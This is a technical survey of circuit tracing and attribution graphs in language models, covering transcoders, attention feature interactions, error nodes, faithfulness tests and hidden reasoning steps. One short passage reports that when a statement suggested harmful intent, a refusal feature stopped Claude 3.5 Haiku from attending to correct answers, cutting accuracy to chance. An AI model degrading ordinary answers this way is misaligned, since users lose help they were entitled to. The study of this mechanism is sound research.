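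$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

If $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0$, this formula gives 0, while an ordinary average would give 0.45. Neurons that respond to the same words but have unrelated or opposite effects therefore stay in separate groups. In tests on prompts about state capitals, at most 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10–23% for standard clustering methods. A researcher still has to choose the number of groups.

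Arora and colleagues avoid labelling neurons from the text immediately around their strongest activations. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

Language models then write several descriptions of each group. To score a description, another model uses it to predict the group's inputs or effects, and ADAG measures the correlation with the true values. On eight groups from the state-capitals task, human and automatic descriptions predicted inputs about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. The automatic descriptions predicted effects better, at 0.81 against 0.65. But ADAG keeps the description with the highest score, which gives it an advantage over a person who writes only one.

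The simplest approach uses a language model for the whole job. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to describe each feature based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then grouped the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest in batches, and finally merged or removed groups.

The test used 100 prompts that need an intermediate step, such as finding a city's state before naming the state's capital. The model produced a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features that were in the pruned graph, and in the third, the graph contained no such features. Suppressing the supernodes it found made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

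A graph with 40 to 80 features cost about five cents to annotate, and one with around 585 cost about 60 cents. At that price, Patel and colleagues could annotate 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and have another model pick ten for them to read. They found two interesting. One was the graph for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma-2-2B continues with "Fork". River features were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River".

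The annotator ignores the graph's edges and has no information about the layer or token at which each feature is active. Its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to recover known steps. Finding the state that links a city to a capital is a much easier test, because the annotator can guess from the prompt which group to look for.

### Tools and computing cost

The main open tool is circuit-tracer, a library built by two researchers on a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It computes and prunes graphs, displays them for labelling, and lets users change features to test an explanation. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) recommend a graphics processor with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Google Colab's free service meets the smaller requirement.

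By default, circuit-tracer explains the smallest set of most likely next tokens that covers 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. Users can instead choose to explain the difference between two logits. The number of backward passes grows with the number of active features, so Hanna and Ameisen calculated incoming edges for only the 7,500 most influential features. Computing a graph then took seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

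Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lets people run the library without writing code. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the 2025 joint report. Neuronpedia (2026) has since added a tool from the OpenMOSS group that also traces attention. Other options include EleutherAI's Attribute library and *CLT-Forge* (2026), which covers transcoder training and graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of graph to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as well as text.

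Training the transcoders takes far more computation than making a graph. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that, on one H100 GPU, a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. Most users therefore depend on transcoders that others have trained. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists cross-layer transcoders for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and for GPT-OSS 20B. For Gemma 3, which goes up to 27 billion parameters, it lists only separate transcoders for each layer.

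## What an attribution graph leaves out

In March 2025 Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their attribution graphs had given them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published case studies all come from that quarter. Some of the failures on the other prompts have known causes. The graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, it doesn't explain whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, and it shows only active features.

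### Copying without a reason

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its attribution graph has a strong edge from features at the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit. This means attention heads copied the name from earlier in the text, which is easy to guess from the prompt. The graph doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than to "visiting" or "sad".

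*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) had already explained how induction heads produce this kind of repetition in small models. The head at the second "Aunt" attends to the word that followed the first, as in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step backwards here.

An attribution graph leaves out even more when the question is multiple-choice. Asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B". The main edge in the graph runs from the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer. The graph leaves out the more interesting earlier step, in which the model picked out 1945 as the right year.

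Both gaps come from freezing the attention weights, which leaves the edges to describe only what the heads copied.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing half. Before softmax, a head's attention to a position is a score, the dot product of a query vector from the attending position and a key vector from the attended one. Each vector is a matrix times the residual stream, leaving aside normalisation and any adjustment for position. If a sparse autoencoder splits both streams into features, the dot product multiplies out into one term per pair. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the formula in full, and in short it is

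$$s = \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, z'_j\, w_{ij} + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the attending position, $z'_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the attended position, and $w_{ij}$ is a weight that depends only on the head and the two features.

If the two activations are 2 and 3 and the weight is 0.5, the pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score. The pair adds nothing if either feature is inactive.

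Softmax makes attention proportional to $e^s$, where $s$ is a position's score, so adding 3 to the score makes the head attend about 20 times more strongly to that position relative to the others. If another position also gains 3, the ratio between the two doesn't change. The pairs for one position therefore explain its score but not the whole attention pattern, which also depends on the other positions' scores. Kamath and colleagues can compute the pairs for every position, but they still have to look for the important negative ones by hand.

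Researchers also need to know which attention heads to examine. In a transcoder graph, an edge may cross several layers, and at each layer the information can pass through any head or none. With 12 heads per layer and five layers to cross, there are $13^5$ possible routes, or about 370,000, not counting the token positions in between. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer, and recording how much each head contributes to the edge. But their method loses the linear treatment of MLPs that transcoders provide, so edges through MLPs may hold only for the prompt they came from.

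### What the pairs revealed

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied the name attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier in the computation, other heads had copied "Aunt" to the first "Sally", because a feature for first names there matched a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names.

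This meant altering 3–10% of the heads. When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. This suggests that other heads normally compensate, as in GPT-2's self-repair. The researchers did not establish how the model would choose the most recent name if the text mentioned several aunts.

In the World War II question, a "correct answer" feature at "1945" matched a feature at the end of the prompt that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. It also matched the query's constant bias term, so these attention heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. The researchers tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to A or C, and the changes in Haiku's answer supported their account.

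Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the right colour and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of that. In both cases, the features behind the answer drew on much the same kinds of features at the word "banana", but different attention heads carried the information. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and "discordance heads" do so when they don't. A graph that adds all the heads together can't show which heads carried the information.

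Swapping one "yellow" feature for one "red" feature in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to check arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", a feature for numbers five apart matched the "5", and again the researchers saw no clear sign that Haiku had worked out the sum first.

Attention can also explain why a model fails to use information it has. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary experiments with 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When each question followed a statement suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Harm-detecting features at the correct option interacted with a refusal feature at the attending position. This lowered the attention score, so the heads that normally pick up the correct answer didn't attend to it. Suppressing the refusal feature raised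 accuracy to 93%.

### Attention tools since then

A head's role on one prompt may be only part of what it does. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool in *HeadVis* that shows a head's behaviour across a large body of text and computes the feature pairs for any two positions on request. They used it to re-examine a head from the multiple-choice study. None of the head's strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. "Answer selection" was a fair description of its role in the original prompt, but the head also took part in classifying sentiment and following a dialogue. Their best guess is that it finds whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copies it.

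The feature pairs can explain attention that makes no sense at the level of words. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The top pair was a feature for Ivory Coast and a feature for Zambia. An earlier head had copied the Zambia feature to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head tends to link a place with something that doesn't belong with it. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

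They also studied another head, which links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The pairs on individual examples suggested that it covers every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. So a list of pairs can correctly describe each example and still fail to predict what the head will do on a new one.

The number of feature pairs is a practical difficulty. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, there are 10,000 pairs to rank for every head. Reading the weights without a prompt involves even more pairs, because any feature in the dictionary could be active. For one set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) counts $24{,}576^2$ possible pairs, about 604 million.

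One way to reduce the number of feature pairs is to train features specifically for attention. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) describes query-key transcoders for GPT-2. In each layer, one transcoder learns features for the queries and another for the keys, and the two are trained together to reproduce every head's attention pattern. Only about 10 to 20 features are active per token, which leaves at most about 400 pairs for any two positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) does not use a large dictionary. It looks for a few directions in which a head's queries and keys match on one kind of information, such as a semantic category, and attributes the attention score to those directions.

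The OpenMOSS group at Fudan University replaces the attention layers with thousands of small trained heads that are rarely active and that each write along a single direction. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Combined with transcoders for the MLPs, these heads give a graph with separate nodes for attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public version for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Clicking on an attention node shows the feature pairs that contributed most to it.

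Another approach is to train the model further so that there is less to explain. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes training that makes each token attend to fewer others. The resulting circuits are those of the modified model, which may work somewhat differently from the original.

### Where the trail ends in an error node

For the World War II answer, Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" feature one step further back, to features for 1945 as the end of the war and others for the question itself. They couldn't find out how the model had combined these features, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

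An attribution graph can't trace influences back past an error node, because error nodes have no incoming edges. These nodes may contain whole concepts, since even a dictionary of millions of features won't have one for every concept the model represents.

Error nodes can dominate the graph when the text is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues describe an obfuscated request that Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active where the reply began, but almost every node on the obfuscated words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This didn't surprise them, because the prompt was so unlike the text that transcoders usually handle. But it is a serious weakness when investigating strange inputs, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

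Larger dictionaries reduce the error, with diminishing returns. Trying to account for attention can increase the error. Kamath and colleagues also tried replacing the attention layers and adding features to their outputs, but in both cases errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. This was one reason they chose features on the residual stream.

A smaller error also doesn't guarantee a better substitute for the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) separately measures how accurately a substitute reproduces each MLP's output and how closely the whole model's predictions match the original's once the substitutes are in place. Transcoders fell between two substitutes built from the MLPs' own neurons on the first measure, but did substantially worse than every neuron-based version on the second. Despite its name, an attribution graph's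 replacement score is closer to the first measure, so a graph can score well even if using the transcoders alone would change the model's answers.

Error nodes do not capture all of the error. Ameisen and colleagues warn that feature labels are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when the features are active. A path made entirely of labelled features may therefore look better explained than it is.

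### Features that stayed inactive

If a user asks Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and says it can't find a record of such a person. The same model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the text is given outside the chat format. A network trained to continue text guesses by default, and later training taught the chat assistant to avoid guessing.

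Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. These features got their main input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, which suggests that "can't answer" is on by default. A second group of features, for unfamiliar names, also contributed, and it too seems to be on by default whenever a name appears.

When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers "Basketball". Features for Jordan activate features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. This suppression is part of why Haiku answers at all, but an ordinary graph of "Basketball" omits it because inactive features have no nodes. The graph shows Jordan and sport leading to basketball, but not the features that might have prevented the answer.

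It is hard to know which inactive features to add. Nearly all of the 30 million features for Haiku are inactive on any prompt, usually for reasons unrelated to the answer. Comparing a known name with an unknown one narrows the search. The researchers looked at features that were active for Jordan or for Batkin, found the "can't answer" group in the Batkin graph, and then traced the inputs to the same features on the Jordan prompt. They could trace inputs to inactive features because the edges into a feature add up to its input, so negative edges exist even when the feature's activation is zero.

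Experiments on the model mostly supported this account. Boosting the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name an apparently random sport, or sometimes chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

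The same circuit may explain how some invented facts arise. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known" features from the Jordan example were active, though more weakly. Recognising the name seems to have been enough to hold back the "can't answer" features, even though the model didn't know the fact the user wanted. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known" features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

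Comparing prompts only works if the researcher already suspects what is missing and can write a prompt that makes it appear. Someone who had seen only the answer about Karpathy, and didn't know that the model's features for doubt are active by default, would have had little reason to try an unknown name. For future work, Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search that would remove active features one at a time and record which inactive ones switch on.

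Reading connections from the weights doesn't solve the problem. The obvious way to filter out the meaningless connections is to discard any between features that are never active together, but this also discards the connection when one feature always switches another off.

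## Whether the traced mechanism is the one the model uses

Even an attribution graph with no error nodes can describe a mechanism that the model doesn't use. Transcoders learn to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs, and more than one procedure can produce the same outputs.

Suppose a network receives four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. It should output 1 if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$, and 0 otherwise. It can do this in two steps:

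$$p = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1) + \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \qquad q = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1) + \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$y = \text{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$$

The first layer sets $p$ to 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ and $q$ to 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer checks that both are 1.

A lookup table can do the same job in one step. Only four of the 16 possible inputs should give 1, and each can have its own neuron to detect it. For example, $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 for the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and 0 for the other 15. Adding the outputs of the four neurons gives the right answer for every input.

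The two networks agree on all 16 inputs, and on every input with fractional values between −1 and 1. They can differ outside that range. For the input $(1.5, -1.5, 0, 0)$, the two-step network gives 1 and the table gives 0. An intervention also distinguishes them, because setting $p$ to 0 breaks the two-step network, while the table has nothing that corresponds to $p$.

The two-step network comes from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. One reader commented that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two procedures can agree on every input and still work differently, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. Correct predictions about new inputs are enough if the goal is to predict what a model will do, but they don't show whether the model worked through the intermediate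 steps.

### How a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism

A transcoder stands in for an MLP's computation, so it can compute its output differently from the MLP even when its features are readable and its error is small. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that researchers underestimated this risk when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders.

Olah's example is a network that takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values, using two neurons per number. A transcoder trained on random lists learns the same neurons. Olah then added one fixed list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, and made it 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects this list and produces all three 1s together, even though the original network never memorised the list. It learned this feature because the sparsity penalty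 is lower when one feature is active than when three are.

If the first number in the list rises slightly, the original network raises only the first output, whereas the memorised feature raises all three because it responds to the sum of the numbers. The memorised feature disappeared when Olah trained the transcoder to match how the network's outputs respond to small input changes, as well as the outputs themselves. Olah presents this as a preliminary result and doubts that an exact match is desirable in a real model, because neurons shared between concepts would add small responses unrelated to the active feature.

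### Testing predictions by perturbation

In a perturbation test, the researcher changes one feature in the language model and checks whether the others change as the attribution graph predicts.

For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in each graph, one at a time, over three layers starting at the layer the feature reads from, and measured the relative change in the activations of later features. They compared these changes with the influence of one feature on another in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two measures put the pairs of features in the same order and 0 means no relationship. Few pairs combined a large predicted influence with no measured effect, or the reverse.

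The graphs are fairly good at identifying which features affect which. But a rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, and influence scores ignore their direction, so a graph would score just as well if it showed one feature activating another that it actually suppresses. Some of the agreement probably also comes from direct edges, where the fixed attention weights almost guarantee it.

A broader test compared the effects of the same change on the original model and the local replacement model, layer by layer. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. The squared error was about 0.4 times the squared length of the effect in the original model. Two effects of equal length with a similarity of 0.8 would have a relative squared error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 =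 0.4$, so the mismatch in direction roughly accounts for the whole error at this layer.

The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction of the change drifts gradually, but its size can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect normalisation is responsible, because the original model rescales the residual stream after a change and the local replacement model doesn't. Separate transcoders for each layer gave similar results for direction. Their error was smaller after one layer, but the largest ones then accumulated error slightly faster.

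These results support the short links in a graph much better than the long chains. An explanation that runs from the first words of the prompt to the final logit depends on many consecutive links, and the local replacement model is least reliable over that distance.

In 2026, *DifFRACT* reported a similar test on an image generator, using separate transcoders for each layer. Ablating one feature at a time in the original generator gave agreement comparable to the 2025 result. The test wasn't identical and the model was very different, so this is better evidence for the general approach than for any graph of a language model.

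### Why the case studies are weaker evidence

The published case studies mostly rely on simpler experiments, which Ameisen and colleagues call very coarse. A graph in principle predicts how changing any feature at any layer will affect any other feature, but the researchers usually changed a whole group of features and checked whether another group or the output moved in the expected direction. Reversing a group of six features can have the expected effect even if only one of them plays the role its label describes.

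The changes were also large, as in the acronym example, so they are weaker evidence of what the features do at their normal strength. Setting features to zero often had too little effect. The researchers think this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism, and the rest keeps working. They also usually reported results for the range of layers where the effect was largest, so the results are a best case.

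As precautions, Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, and gave most weight to changes in the model's output, which the set-up doesn't guarantee.

The most convincing experiments test a specific prediction. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changes its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answers 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such numbers.

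### What a random control can miss

Researchers commonly check a group of components by comparing it with a random group of the same size. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how a group can pass this check without carrying any information about the question.

Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct option's lead over the other by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons on ten new questions reduced the lead by 24%. But replacing their activations with values from other capital-city questions changed nothing, because the activations were nearly constant, typically differing by about 0.12 from an average size of about 2.5. The answer depended on this nearly constant signal, and the tests found no sign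 that the neurons carried information about specific cities such as Paris or Stockholm.

A stricter control is to run the whole method on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper lists cases in which input attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery similarly produced plausible but false explanations of untrained networks. It recommends that researchers report how much stronger a result is in the trained model than in an untrained one.

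Readable features are not enough to show that the traced mechanism is the one the model uses. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points during training, but which scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from being present in the activations to explaining the computation. They reserve the upper end for features whose effect on behaviour researchers have measured by intervention.

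### Steps that cross-layer features may skip

Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph includes a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the same graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthen each other over several layers. In the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder, features in layer 1 replace all of these interactions.

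Shortening the seven-step path does little harm, because its features all carry the same information. It also makes tracing more reliable, since a long chain breaks if any one transcoder lacks the feature. Removing the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark is more serious. A cross-layer feature has a different output vector for each later layer, so a single Copenhagen feature could write "Copenhagen" to one layer and "Denmark" to another. The graph would then show Copenhagen leading directly to Denmark, even if the model needed an intermediate Denmark feature.

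Nobody knows whether the model needs this exchange, because the separate transcoders could have introduced it. Ameisen and colleagues say only that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to the extent that the original model contains the exchange.

The two-step network from the start of this section removes that uncertainty, because its builders chose its weights by hand. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Separate transcoders for the two layers recovered both steps.

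A feature that is already active in an early layer can take over later work because this adds little to the sparsity penalty. The penalty depends on the length of a feature's output vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features with the same activation would have a total length of 4. The tanh function in the penalty can further reduce the amount added by the single feature's extra length.

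The researchers suggest penalising the vector for each layer separately. A reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported that it had little effect on how the active features were spread across the layers.

Real language models show signs of the same tendency. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders trained on the same data had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the positive contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

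For one prompt, the two kinds of transcoder suggested different mechanisms for how Gemma-2-2B produces "sell" in the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", from the widely copied MIT software licence. With separate transcoders, two groups of features combined to produce the word, one for words about selling and one for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggested that the model relied partly on general grammar. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb group, so the output looked purely memorised.

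The verb features also activated on 11 of 20 other texts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". This is good evidence that something like these features exists in the model, but weaker evidence that the model relies on them to recite the licence. The researchers accept that the memorisation account could be correct.

### Whether only one circuit fits

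In the examples so far, a transcoder replaced one mechanism with another. It is also possible for several explanations to fit the same network equally well. Méloux and colleagues made this case in 2025 using small networks trained on logical functions, where they could check every candidate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises their findings, which support an argument of this form:

1. Researchers accept a circuit as an explanation if it passes certain tests, such as reproducing the network's output or matching its internal states under interventions.
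2. When researchers check every candidate in a small network, many pass. Méloux and colleagues found several circuits with no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network's states under intervention. Larger networks had more.
3. Some of these explanations contradict each other, so they can't all be right.
4. A search usually returns only one of them, and the tests give no reason to prefer it.
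5. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that a circuit is the mechanism the network uses.

One reply is that better interventions would rule out some of the candidate explanations. Suppose either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce an answer. "A produces it" and "B produces it" are equally simple, and both fit the output. If only A produced it, removing A would destroy the answer, and the same goes for B. But the answer remains when either one is removed alone, which leaves "either A or B produces it". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point with a two-pathway example. The completeness test for GPT-2's indirect-object circuit works in a similar way, by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model.

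This reply shows that some apparent conflicts are really redundancy, but it doesn't settle the matter. In the small networks, several algorithms were still consistent with the results of interventions on internal states, so the interventions researchers normally use may not be enough to identify a single algorithm.

Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* tested a related idea by training small networks in ways that encourage sparse weights and activity. Encouraging sparsity was only weakly related to having a unique circuit, while wider layers led to many more equivalent circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation can also give the wrong answer, as in the two-step network, where the sparsity penalty favoured the lookup table.

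Olah gives a better reason for some optimism about transcoders, which is that they have to match the model after every layer. This rules out many alternatives that would match only the final output. Two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this constraint, because an early feature can supply a later layer's output without going through the steps in between.

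Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the field on more general grounds. They argue that neural networks contain explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. Even if they are right, the available experiments may not be able to answer that question.

### Non-uniqueness in language models

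Nobody can check every possible circuit in a large language model, and how many different circuits there are depends on what counts as different. Under the basic definition in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), two circuits are different if they differ at all, even by one useless connection. The paper therefore also defines a strong form, in which two circuits both reproduce the behaviour but share few connections.

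Yavuz looked for separate groups within small sets of neurons, starting from a Goodfire demonstration in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 with those neurons removed and 0.91 when 18 random neurons were removed instead. This shows that the group matters, but not how many of the 18 were needed.

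Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions for three smaller models. For each question that a model answered correctly, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about the intermediate step, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the original one. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

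A few neurons were often enough to change the model's preferred answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest successful subsets had four, seven and eight neurons in the three models. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the correct answer, but in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming.

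The result shows that changing an answer doesn't identify a unique set of responsible neurons. All 12 neurons could still belong to one mechanism rather than two rival ones. Activations from an unrelated question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

### Selected cases and independent checks

The published case studies are also a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues, who built the method, drew them from the quarter or so of prompts where they judged the insight satisfying. They describe the case studies as a biased sample that proves certain mechanisms exist. One well-tested example is enough to show that a mechanism occurs, but the selected examples can't show how common it is. For instance, the researchers found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model might not have planned,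 or the transcoder might have lacked the right features.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a behaviour that other researchers had already explained. GPT-2 small should complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones, with a cutoff that depends on the starting year.

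Goodfire trained its own cross-layer transcoder and found relevant features, including several that activate just before larger numbers. But the feature with the most influence on "18" promoted much the same years regardless of the starting year. For example, it raised the logit of 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature contributed only for starting years from 1706 to 1714. The transcoder's features were related to the task but divided the computation differently from the neurons. Goodfire built the graph from a single prompt and chose the clearest features by hand, so this is a partial replication.

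Other studies from 2026 tested circuits made of a model's own components rather than transcoder features. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes finding circuits for different versions of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, and testing each circuit on the other versions. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. A circuit can therefore reproduce the model's behaviour on the prompts used to find it but fail when the wording changes, perhaps because the model then uses a different mechanism.

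*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits built from whole components, such as attention heads, were consistent across examples of a task but not specific to that task. If much the same components turn up for unrelated tasks, finding them in a new trace is weak evidence of how the model produced that particular answer.

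## Reasoning steps the model does not write down

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. It could also skip Texas, because many texts mention Dallas and Austin together and training on them can link the two names directly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues guard against such shortcuts in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by excluding questions whose starting name and answer may have appeared together in training.

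The answer is "Austin" either way, so distinguishing the two requires evidence from inside the model. An intermediate step should meet three conditions:

1. The model represents the step. Researchers can find "Texas" in the activations, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.
2. The step lies on the path to the output. The prompt activates "Texas", and removing "Texas" weakens "Austin".
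3. Changing the step changes the answer in the predicted way. With California in place of Texas, the model should answer "Sacramento".

The third condition is the hardest to meet by accident, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but few would make it answer "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, there would be no intermediate value to replace.

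### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In the attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues built for this prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group of "say a capital" features. The two paths meet at features for saying "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" group largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

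For the third condition, the researchers took California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but some needed stronger activations.

The Dallas example therefore meets all three conditions, but the graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. Suppose the Texas path adds 3 to the Austin logit, the shortcut adds 2, and no other city gets more than 1. Either path alone would be enough to produce "Austin". After the swap, the shortcut still adds 2 to Austin, so the California path has to add more than 2 to Sacramento. The swap shows that the two-step path can determine the answer at the strength the researchers chose. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came from that path,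 so the question of whether Haiku reasoned or remembered has no single answer here.

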